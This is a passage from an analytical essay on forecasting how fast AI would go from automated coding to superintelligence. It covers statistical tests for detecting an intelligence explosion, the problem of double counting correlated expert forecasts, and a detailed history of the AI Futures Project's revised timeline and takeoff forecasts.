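| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many small ideas, the observer gets a lot of data while capability is still fairly low. If it consists of a few large ones, most of the explosion is over before there are enough waiting times to compare. In mathematical terms, let $\ell = 0.39 \ln(1+h)$ be the amount that each idea adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. After $k$ ideas the two hypotheses differ by $k\ell$, and the next wait provides evidence roughly proportional to $(k\ell)^2$. Adding this up over $n$ ideas gives a total proportional to $\ell^2 n^3$. When $\ell$ is small, the number of ideas needed is therefore approximately

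$$n \approx 3.2\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

For 1% ideas this gives about 129, very close to the exact answer of 130. It is less accurate for large ideas.

A real observer would know less than the test assumes. It takes as given the normal rate of ideas, how much each idea would speed up the next and when the acceleration would have started. Li and colleagues suspect that not knowing the normal rate would raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%, though they haven't proved it. Recognising an idea is also difficult. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. But the test uses only arrival times, and someone inside a company could also look at what the ideas were, how much computing power the experiments used and whether people were still directing the work.

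The model makes simplifying assumptions that affect the explosion itself. Ideas never make AI worse, the exponent stays at 0.39, and computing power and data never run short. If every improvement takes a fixed time to put into use, capability never becomes infinite, but it still grows extremely fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months. The figures in months also depend on the assumption that capability initially doubles about every four and a half months, so Li and colleagues present them as illustrations, not forecasts.

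In the model, a government that waits for proof may start preparing too late. Suppose that each idea doubles AI's capability and that a safety measure takes twelve months to prepare. To have a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion, the government must start while the expected time to the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. That time is already down to 4.5 months when the model begins, at the point where AI has taken over all AI research, so the government would have to start before then. The observer wouldn't reach a decision until an average of 17 months after that point.

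## Counting the same evidence twice

In an earlier example, a reader judged that a careful attempt had produced a coherent one-year path, and raised the chance of a takeoff under one year from 30% to 37%. Suppose this reader then hears a podcast in which one of the scenario's writers explains the same path. It sounds just as coherent as before, so the reader applies the same weights of 60%, 50% and 40% again:

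| Time from AC to ASI | Start | After the scenario | After the podcast (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 30% | 37% | 44% |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Longer than 3 years, or never | 40% | 33% | 26% |

The reader should have stayed at 37%. The writer was describing a path the reader already knew was coherent, so the podcast would have sounded coherent however long takeoff lasts. Double counting means treating pieces of evidence that share a source as independent. Ten such updates would raise the forecast to 84%, even though the reader would still know of only one path.

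The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is

$$P(L_i \mid E_1, E_2) \propto P(L_i)\,P(E_1 \mid L_i)\,P(E_2 \mid L_i, E_1)$$

The last factor is the chance of seeing the second piece if takeoff has that length and the reader has already seen the first. For a retelling, it is close to 100% in every row, so the forecast doesn't change. If a different team had made its own attempt, connected to the first only by the true length of takeoff, the factor would be 60%, 50% and 40% again, and 44% would be right.

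### How evidence gets counted twice

The overlap is easiest to see when a scenario comes with a model. A reader whom *AI 2027* has persuaded shouldn't update again because its accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* matches it. The forecast's guesses of 4, 19 and 95 years for successive steps without AI help aren't fully independent either. The AI Futures Project explains that some of them relied on a figure for diminishing returns, which the forecasters had worked out from their guess for the step from SC to SAR. If that guess was wrong, it probably made others wrong too.

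Forecasts by members of one group overlap in a similar way. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead publish separate forecasts, but they use the same model and influence one another. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI's help with coding was doubling every five months. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested about three and a half months, but he chose five partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Any agreement between his estimate and theirs therefore partly reflects their own opinion.

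Experts who have never worked together may still have read each other's work. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE model both use her method. With recent data, Davidson's model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE gives 2034. The similarity supports those dates less than it seems to, because a mistake in the brain comparison would affect both models.

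Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for human-level AI. They think this agreement strengthens the signal because the methods are independent, though they note that all the methods have significant limitations. But the methods don't seem fully independent, because people who bet on prediction markets can read the models, and the researchers who answer surveys see the same new AI systems as everyone else.

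The prior can also include the evidence already, as in the running example. The starting figures of 30%, 30% and 40% come from Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*. Someone who adopted his figures because they trust his judgment has already taken account of the story's reasoning, and shouldn't go to 37% after reading it. The update is correct only for a reader who arrived at the same figures some other way. Similarly, Kokotajlo already gave some weight to AI companies' revenue in his December 2025 forecast, so someone who starts from that forecast can count the revenue figures published since then as new evidence, but not the whole revenue trend.

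Double counting is hardest to notice when a scenario's conclusion is used as a setting in a model. In February 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project's model gave a two-year takeoff, but the project had first fitted the model to the takeoff in *AI 2027*, stretched to match the measured pace. The only new information was the allowance for slower growth in computing power and staff. Citing the result as independent support for *AI 2027* would therefore count the scenario twice.

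### What correlated estimates are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information is lost when sources depend on one another. Suppose there are $n$ estimates of the same quantity, such as the date of AC. The errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, all the estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation $\rho$. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$, the error of the average has variance

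$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With independent estimates it would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as informative:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Four estimates with a correlation of 0.7 are worth $4/3.1$, or about 1.3 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$:

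| Correlation between errors | 2 estimates | 4 estimates | 10 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | None |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, agree that another correlated expert usually adds very little.

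The same arithmetic applies to likelihood ratios if the assumptions hold and the estimates are identical. Suppose four forecasters report the same thing, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a takeoff under one year. One report would raise a forecast of 30% to 46%. Four independent reports would have a combined ratio of $2^4$, or 16, and raise the forecast to 87%. With a correlation of 0.7, the combined ratio is $2^{1.29}$, or about 2.4, and the forecast rises only to 51%.

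A correlation of 0.7 isn't extreme for experts. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study it describes, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.60. These are correlations between people's answers, which aren't the same as correlations between their errors. For example, two perfect forecasters would always agree without making any errors.

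In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) found that a combined forecast is quite sensitive to how dependent its sources are. His reasons for the dependence included shared training, shared data and similar statistical methods. Broomell and Budescu modeled such reasons mathematically and found that the correlation between the pieces of evidence was especially important. If test scores and revenue have a correlation of 0.7, an expert who looks only at test scores and another who looks only at revenue can have opinions with a correlation of up to 0.7, even if they have never met. Random errors from carelessness would lower this correlation and make the experts look more independent, so a low correlation doesn't prove quality.

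### Three methods that agreed

The most prominent recent claim of agreement came in August 2026, when the AI Futures Project began dating AC in three ways:

- **Time horizon:** extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI can complete until it reaches a length that seems to require AC.
- **Uplift:** extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding at leading companies until the speed-up is large enough for AC.
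- **Revenue:** extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue until it reaches a level that seems to require AC.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three "independently" gave him basically the same date. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, and took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident. He then noticed that the pace of events relative to *AI 2027* pointed to a similar date, and called this another interesting convergence.

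The three methods share most of their calculations. Each one estimates how advanced AI must be for AC to arrive, but the same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same forecasts of computing power, research staff and AI's help with research. Halstead noted that some of these inputs were rough and that nobody had updated them since December. If computing power grows more slowly than forecast, all three dates will be too early.

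Kokotajlo's guesses also matter a lot. The simplest version of the uplift method extrapolates the part of the speed-up above 1. He estimated that AI currently made coding 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that AC would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

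and puts AC in about mid-2028. The starting value of 2 is a compromise between very different measurements, and using one of those instead changes the date:

| Current coding speed-up | Basis | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Top of the range in METR's study | Mid-2029 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | Mid-2028 |
| 4 times | Average in Anthropic's staff survey | Late 2027 |

The revenue method leaves similar room for judgment. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected this to slow and used a median of five to seven times a year. That is reasonable, but someone who already expected AC in 2028 might find guesses that lead to 2028 more natural. The forecasters admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs,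 except that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

The comparison with *AI 2027* reuses some of the same data. The AI Futures Project has measured progress against the story partly by task length, uplift and revenue, the indicators behind the three methods. The story's dates also reflect what Kokotajlo expected when he helped write it. The agreement also depends on the pace he assumes. At 75% of the story's speed, AC arrives in mid-2027. To get early 2028, he tried 60%, which is below the 70% to 90% that the project had just estimated.

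All four approaches could also be wrong for the same reason. Halstead mentioned that a rumoured backlog of improvements in pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text) might make progress unusually fast in 2026. If so, task lengths, uplift and revenue would probably rise together, and each would make AC look closer than it is.

### How much confidence the agreement justifies

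The agreement is still some evidence, because the three methods have different weaknesses. For time horizons, nobody knows what length of task corresponds to AC, or whether any finite length does. Uplift has a clearer endpoint but is hard to measure. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies use to serve customers. A mistake about profit margins wouldn't affect the time-horizon date. The methods could easily have given dates more than a year apart, as the table of speed-ups suggests, so there was some risk that Kokotajlo's guesses would turn out to be inconsistent.

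In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, Winkler and Clemen (2004) tested whether averaging people's estimates of correlations makes them more accurate. Averaging one expert's estimates from several methods helped, but averaging estimates from several experts helped much more. Kokotajlo's three dates are mostly like one expert's estimates from several methods. If the same pattern holds for guesses about AI dates, which nobody has shown, he would gain more from finding out whether a well-informed stranger's guesses also led to 2028.

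Agreement by itself is also a poor sign of accuracy. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) studied expert forecasts whose outcomes were later known and found that the level of agreement among experts didn't predict how well the panel performed.

Suppose the errors in the four dates have a correlation of 0.7, though nobody has measured it. If one method alone has a margin of error of four years either way, combining all four reduces it to about three and a half years, whereas four independent methods would reduce it to two. Kokotajlo's adjustment was closer to the smaller reduction. He became "slightly more confident" than the model and moved his date for AC one month earlier because of the comparison with *AI 2027*. He overstated how independent the methods were, but his change was modest enough to be reasonable.

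Combining the three methods doesn't exaggerate their agreement either. The model takes a weighted mixture, so if each method gives AC a 40% chance of arriving before a certain date, the mixture also gives 40%, however many methods there are. This in effect assumes that agreement adds no confidence. Kokotajlo's extra confidence was a separate adjustment, so a reader who disagrees with it can easily remove it.

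All of this agreement concerns the date of AC, so it can affect a takeoff forecast only through that date. Suppose a reader responds to it by raising the chance of AC before 2031 from 40% to 45%. If an early AC makes a takeoff under one year 25 percentage points more likely, as in the earlier example, the forecast rises by $0.05 \times 25$, or 1.25 points, to about 31%.

### Tracing evidence to its source

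Before updating, a reader can list everything that seems to support a short takeoff and note the source of each item. Two items share a source if they rely on the same measurement, the same model or the same person's judgment. The reader should update on that shared source once. For every other item, the reader should estimate how much more likely it would be if takeoff were going to be short than if it were not, given everything already counted.

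Here is how that might work for someone who reached the starting figures without relying on Lifland:

| Item | Source | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors | A coherent short path, which raises 30% to 37% |
| *Takeoff Forecast* | Two of the same authors | How uncertain they are, but no second coherent path |
| Lifland's podcast interview | One of the same authors | How they wrote the story, which may change the weights for the first item |
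| Agreement on the date of AC | One model and mostly one person's guesses | About one percentage point, through the date of AC |
| P-Zero's tests of research taste | New measurements of a 2026 model | Some direct evidence about takeoff |

The last row would be different for someone who started from Lifland's August 2026 forecast. Lifland had already changed his inputs because of P-Zero's tests, so that reader would have no further adjustment to make for them.

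The middle row shows why an item from a familiar source can still be useful. If Lifland had said in the interview that the team tried fifty versions of the takeoff and published the only coherent one, the reader should have corrected the original update by making the weights for the story more equal, rather than adding a second update.

Often nobody can trace all the shared evidence. Zeckhauser (1968), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, examined how to pool people's judgments when they share some experience but can't identify which parts. A forecaster in this position can at least calculate the results for complete overlap and for no overlap, which are 37% and 44% in the running example. The right answer will usually lie between them.

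### Discarding too much

A new forecast that probably overlaps with an earlier one still adds a little evidence, though a reader who has learned to look for overlap may start to dismiss it entirely. Suppose a second team also produces a coherent one-year path, and the reader thinks there is a 75% chance that it essentially copied the first team's reasoning and a 25% chance that it made a separate attempt. If takeoff will last under one year, the chance that the second attempt succeeds given that the first did is $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.6$, or 90%. The same calculation gives 87.5% and 85% for the rows for longer takeoffs. The forecast for under one year therefore rises from 37% to 38%. If the chance of copying were only 50%, the forecast would rise to 39%.

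Deciding in advance to ignore the second team as a copy of the first would cause only a small error in that case, but a much larger one if the second team failed. A copy of a successful attempt would have succeeded, so a failure shows that the team was working separately, and the reader should count it in full. That would bring the forecast back down to about 30%.

Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often disagree greatly about when advanced AI will arrive. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AC were more than two years apart, even though they use the same model. Since two such people could have disagreed, their agreement is some evidence. If they argued until their dates matched, readers would see more agreement but might learn less from it.

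Additional opinions help most when they are chosen for their differences. Broomell and Budescu describe a formula by the psychologist Robin Hogarth for the correlation between a group's average forecast and the truth. If three forecasters each have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and 0.8 with one another, their average has a correlation of 0.64 with the truth. Adding a fourth forecaster with the same correlations raises it to 0.65. Adding a less accurate forecaster instead, with a correlation of 0.5 with the truth but only 0.3 with the others, raises it to 0.71.

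## How published takeoff forecasts have been revised

The AI Futures Project published its first takeoff forecast with *AI 2027* in April 2025 and updated its forecasts in December 2025, April 2026 and August 2026. Over that period, its dates for full coding automation moved years later, then partly back. Its forecasters changed their minds much less about takeoff speed, although the medians below range from one to five years.

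| Date | Whose forecast | Takeoff measured | Median | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *Takeoff Forecast* | SC to ASI, with fixed computing power | 13 months | Just under 50% | – |
| December 2025 | Model with Lifland's settings | AC to ASI | About 5 years | 26% | 43% |
| December 2025 | Lifland's overall view | AC to ASI | About 2 years | 30% | 60% |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's overall view | AC to ASI | About 1.5 years | – | – |
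| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's overall view | Length of takeoff | About 1 year | – | – |
| April 2026 | Both | Dates only | – | – | – |
| August 2026 | Lifland's overall view | AC to ASI | 2 years | – | – |

A dash means that the forecaster gave no such figure in writing. The "just under 50%" follows from the median of 13 months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the inputs for the first row together, and they say the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view. The difference between its 13 months and Lifland's two years is therefore partly a difference between two people, not just a change in Lifland's opinion. Kokotajlo's median seems to have gone from about 13 months to 18 and then back down to 12. The starting point also changed from SC to the less demanding AC, which makes the same takeoff look longer.

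### How the April 2025 forecast worked

Kokotajlo and Lifland began by guessing how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, using a fixed supply of chips. They then divided by the speed-up that AI would provide. Since the speed-up grows along the way, they had it rise exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. If people alone would need $H$ years, and the speed-up rises from $m_A$ to $m_B$, the step takes

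$$t = H \times \frac{1/m_A - 1/m_B}{\ln(m_B/m_A)}$$

Applying this formula to their median guesses comes close to reproducing the published results:

| Step | Years without AI | Speed-up | Calculated time | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 times | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

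The published figure for the first step is lower because the forecasters also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder (SC) would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The three calculated times add up to about ten months, but the full simulation gives thirteen. Each step has a small chance of taking much longer, which makes the median total higher than the sum of the three medians.

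Some of the inputs are very sensitive to others. To get the 19 years, the forecasters assumed that building an AI as good as the company's median researcher would require ten years of human research in total, and that matching the best researcher would require five more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The step from SAR to SIAR is defined as twice as large, so it multiplies the total by $1.5^2$, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. If matching the best researcher took ten extra years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years instead of 19.

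The forecasters estimated the SAR's speed-up in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24 times. 417 felt too high to them, and they settled on 25. The two lower estimates relied on small surveys, including one of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This was a reasonable way to guess when nobody had better data, but it means judgement determined much of the April forecast.

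Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch for estimates. Three of them gave a combined median of one year for the step from SAR to SIAR, more than three times the published figure. But they thought a very long delay was much less likely. Their 90th percentile was 2.1 years, compared with 56 years in the simulation.

### Why the December 2025 model was slower

The AI Futures Project compared the two models from the same starting point, SC. The new model's median was longer, but it gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median. Its chance of a takeoff in under one year is lower, at 26%, partly because that figure measures takeoff from AC rather than SC. By coincidence, 38% is also the share of simulations in which improvements in research taste alone would make progress accelerate.

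The December model predicted a slower takeoff mainly because the forecasters had changed how they estimated the feedback loop. In April they had used their guess about the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher to calculate how quickly returns to research diminish. In December they used the speed at which AIs had passed through the range of human ability on various measures to estimate how fast AI's research taste would improve. The new estimate usually implied a weaker loop.

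The new model also included growth in computing power, which makes extremely slow takeoffs less likely because more chips can make up for a weak feedback loop. The old model had no other way to reach superintelligence if the loop faded, so its 80% interval ran past 2100. Only 17% of simulations had a loop as strong as the old median, so at least 21 of the 38 percentage points must come from simulations with a weaker loop and help from other sources, mostly extra computing power.

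Very little of this revision came from watching AI improve after April. The forecasters used historical data, but they could have used most of it in the first model. On 8 January 2026, they corrected the comparison, making the new model's takeoff a bit slower than they had first reported.

Lifland then moved partway back towards a fast takeoff, mainly to account for the automation of chip-making and the wider economy. These take longer to have an effect than better software does, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. According to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 clarification, his median was a year and a half later than the model's for AC and a year and a half earlier for TED-AI.

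Lifland made the same kind of adjustment in August. This makes sense while the model omits chip-making, but if a later version includes it, he will have to remove his adjustment to avoid counting the effect twice. Kokotajlo also moved probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones in December, and said he had "just eyeballed" the resulting distribution.

### Where the five-year delay came from

The December revision is better known for its effect on timelines. With Lifland's median settings, the model's date for SC moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the delay of about five years:

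| Change | Delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| The length of tasks AI could do grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | New observation |
| Other changes to the settings | About 0.4 years | Mostly judgement |
| AI speeds up research less before SC | About 2 years | Corrected errors and new structure |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year | Revised projections |
| Research needs computing power for experiments | About 1 year | New structure |

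On this accounting, new measurements of AI caused only about an eighth of the delay. Even that share may be an overestimate, because the comparison used tasks that AI completes 80% of the time and left out Claude Opus 4.5's good results at the 50% level.

The two years in the middle row came from two problems. The first was that the old timelines model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But improvements get harder to find, so the doubling would raise the growth rate only for a while. The forecasters hadn't realised they were making this assumption. Their takeoff forecast, published on the same day, allowed for diminishing returns, so the two supplements contradicted each other.

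The second problem was how the model estimated AI's speed-up of research between the present and SC. It assumed that an AI halfway to SC would provide half of SC's speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If SC makes research five times as fast, an AI halfway there makes it $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as fast. The new model gives much lower values for the speed-up before SC. Half of the difference came from a bug in the old code and half from the choice of a more optimistic method.

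The five-year figure also depends on the choice of old forecast. If the length of tasks AI can do grows exponentially, the old model gives September 2028, which makes the delay three and a quarter years.

### titotal's critique

Some of these problems were in a part of the model that a physicist who blogs as titotal had criticised in June 2025. The critique was about the date of SC, not takeoff, and mainly challenged the assumption that the length of tasks AI can do might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

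On a curve like this, SC's arrival date depends surprisingly little on AI's current ability. Suppose the next doubling takes five months and SC is ten doublings away. SC arrives in 50 months at a constant pace, or in about 33 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If today's AI could handle only tasks a thousand times shorter, SC would be twenty doublings away. That would take 100 months at a constant pace, but only about 44 with shrinking doublings, which is eleven months longer than from the higher starting point.

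titotal also questioned how the model filled in AI's speed-up of research between the present and SC. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the critique had found some real mistakes, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. But they still thought that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that the model was worth publishing.

The later model has a new method for estimating the speed-up before SC, but it kept the accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project defends the curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which steady exponential growth would never achieve. This is a good argument that growth must speed up at some point, but it can't show when, or whether 10% is the right amount. The choice of curve still matters a lot. With Kokotajlo's December settings, switching to exponential growth delayed AC by five years, to 2034, although also using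 the faster trend of recent years brought it back to 2030.

In August 2026 the forecasters reduced their dependence on this assumption by giving the most weight to extrapolating how much AI speeds up coding. They did so partly because the exact shape of the curve matters less with that method. The new approach answers titotal's main objection better than the December model did.

Lifland made his timelines somewhat longer in May 2025 after feedback, according to a note on the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*. In July he moved his median for TED-AI from 2031 to 2033 because of corrections to the model and METR's finding that coding tools had slowed some developers down. The two-year change doesn't show how much each contributed.

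### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project brought Kokotajlo's median for AC forward by about a year and a half, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo listed the main reasons:

- METR had released a new version of its tests of task length, and it showed a faster trend.
- New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued that trend.
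- He and Lifland now thought that task lengths were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with 5.5 months before.
- Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered the task length he thought AC required from three years to one.

Most of this revision came from new observations, but the last reason is a judgement about what the observations mean. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each moves his date a little over six months earlier, or about a third of the total change. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the forecasters appear to have left takeoff speed roughly unchanged, though medians alone can't establish that.

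The August revision had more to do with takeoff, because it added the time needed to retrain AIs with new algorithms. If superintelligence requires five successive generations of AI and each training run lasts six weeks, takeoff must last at least thirty weeks, however fast the AIs discover new algorithms. The same delay makes little difference to a ten-year takeoff. The change made takeoff somewhat slower with both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's settings.

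P-Zero's tests of research taste had the opposite effect on Lifland's forecast. He raised his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one from 3.7 times to 4 times. Together, these changes make AI's taste grow about 16% faster, in logarithmic terms, for the same increase in effective compute. With the December model's median values, each doubling of research speed from taste alone had taken about 20% longer than the one before. A 16% improvement would reduce that to about 7%, close to the point where the doublings stop getting longer.

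The forecasters also fixed an error in the August update. Their calculations had assumed that AI wasn't yet speeding up its own development, which had become less and less true. The error made the model's dates for AC too early.

| Revision | New observations | Corrected errors | Changed structure | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Slower growth in task length | Missing diminishing returns; a bug in AI's speed-up | Research taste, experiments and growing computing power | Lifland's faster takeoff |
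| April 2026 | New models and new METR tests | None reported | None reported | A lower requirement for AC |
| August 2026 | Research taste, coding speed-up and revenue | AI's present help with research | Retraining time and new ways to date AC | Each forecaster's own adjustments |

In an AXRP interview published that month, Lifland still gave a median of two years from AC to superintelligence. The retraining delay and the evidence on taste may have roughly offset each other, or the adjustments he made beyond the model may have mattered more than either.

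### Davidson and Houlden's model

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden have modelled takeoff separately in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They ask what happens if AI does all AI research and no one adds computing power. Their answer depends mainly on $r$, which has to be above 1 for software progress to accelerate.

Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson's best guess for $r$ fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by early 2025. If $r$ stays constant, each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. Each doubling is therefore about 29% shorter than the last under the older estimate and 11% shorter under the newer one. If the first doubling takes three months, an infinite series of doublings would take about ten months under the older estimate and more than two years under the newer one.

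This change was in the same direction as the AI Futures Project's December revision. The two aren't fully independent, since the April 2025 supplement borrowed Davidson's way of modelling diminishing returns, but they rely on different evidence. Davidson and Houlden mostly use data on efficiency, such as how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old AI, while the AI Futures Project focuses on research taste.

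Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that measuring efficiency alone would underestimate $r$, because a better algorithm can also do things that an older one couldn't do with any amount of computing power. Similarly, they argue, Magnus Carlsen wouldn't play chess as well as the best programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate of $r$ to allow for such gains, but Kokotajlo and Lifland considered this correction too small. Nobody has a good way to measure the gains directly, so the disagreement is largely a difference in intuition.

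Davidson and Houlden also report results that don't fit the table of takeoff forecasts. Davidson's 2023 report gave a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate by itself after full automation. Their later paper gives a roughly 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. The 65% and 60% figures describe different events, so the lower one isn't a revision of the higher. Neither figure is a forecast of the time from AC to ASI, because nobody knows how many years of ordinary progress lie between those milestones.

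### How newspapers misread the revisions

After the December update, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast dates. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". He had moved the dates later, but some articles measured the change incorrectly.

The AI Futures Project says that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others compared the year it had previously considered most likely, 2027, with the date the new model gave at its median settings. In the earlier made-up example, the mode was 2027 and the median was 2030, so a journalist who compared the two would report a three-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

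The articles also attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. The model's website showed those settings by default, and Lifland expected AC more than two years later than Kokotajlo did. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, a delay of about three and a half years. When a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog described the shift in AC as 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied that his own was more like 2027 to 2029.

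The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new modes prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first and wrote to the publications. Only one replied, and it denied making a mistake. All the coverage was about dates, although the project considers takeoff speed at least as important to forecast.

### Is correcting a model Bayesian updating?

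The program behind the April 2025 timelines had a bug that made it produce earlier dates than its assumptions implied, and its builders didn't know. Correcting it brought their forecast back into line with what they already believed. The revision came from checking their own work, not from new evidence about AI.

A forecaster can still treat discovering an error as evidence if they had allowed for mistakes beforehand. In the earlier example, a forecaster's model gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within a year of AC, but she said 38% because she had doubts about the model. If she then discovers a serious error in it, ordinary updating by Bayes's rule takes her to the 10% she would give if the model were wrong. She fixes the error, and the model now gives 26%. If she is 80% confident in the repaired version and would otherwise still say 10%, her forecast rises to about 23%. This rise comes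 from working out what the corrected assumptions imply rather than from ordinary updating.

Lifland had allowed for unknown flaws in the model when forecasting timelines. In April 2025, one version of the model forecast SC for December 2028, but his own median was 2030, partly because he suspected such flaws. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate. He makes a smaller allowance for the new model because the team has tested it more thoroughly.

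When a model is corrected, other people should change their forecasts only in proportion to how much they relied on it. If someone gave the model a quarter of the weight in their forecast, and fixing a bug lowers its probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 30%, their own probability should fall by five percentage points. Someone who never used the model has nothing to correct, though they might reasonably trust the next model a little less.

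Adding a missing process, such as retraining, is a mixture of the two. The forecasters already knew that companies have to train new models, but they didn't know how much this would slow takeoff in their simulations until they calculated it.

### What a revision record should contain

A useful record of revisions compares forecasts by the same forecaster that use the same milestones, statistic and assumptions about government action. When a definition changes, the forecaster can report the forecast under both definitions once, as the AI Futures Project did when it calculated takeoff from superhuman coder (SC) with the new model. For takeoff, the probabilities of finishing within one year and within three years are more useful than a median because they can account for the possibility that takeoff never finishes.

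A record of a revised forecast should also show how much of the change came from each cause. The best way is to run the old model with the new data and the new model with the old data, but the results depend on the order of the changes. Suppose a forecaster expected ten more doublings of four months each, and now expects twelve of five months each. The total rises from 40 months to 60. If the forecaster changes the number of doublings first, the extra doublings account for 8 of the 20 added months and the slower pace for 12. If the pace changes first, each accounts for 10. The record should state which order the forecaster used, or give the range of results across orders.

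Old forecasts also need to stay available, because a long series can reveal habits that a single revision can't. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Five moves in the same direction suggest that he may have been updating too slowly, since a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way new evidence will move a probability. This is only weak evidence, because several real surprises in a row sometimes point the same way. His next two revisions moved the median later, and the one in April 2026 moved it earlier again.

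By these standards, the AI Futures Project's record on timelines is unusually good. The project lists its past medians with reasons, admits errors and gives the size of each major change in the December model. Its record on takeoff is much less complete. The written August update explains that retraining slows takeoff and that better research taste speeds it up, but it doesn't give the updated probabilities of takeoff taking less than one year or less than three, or the effect of each change on them.
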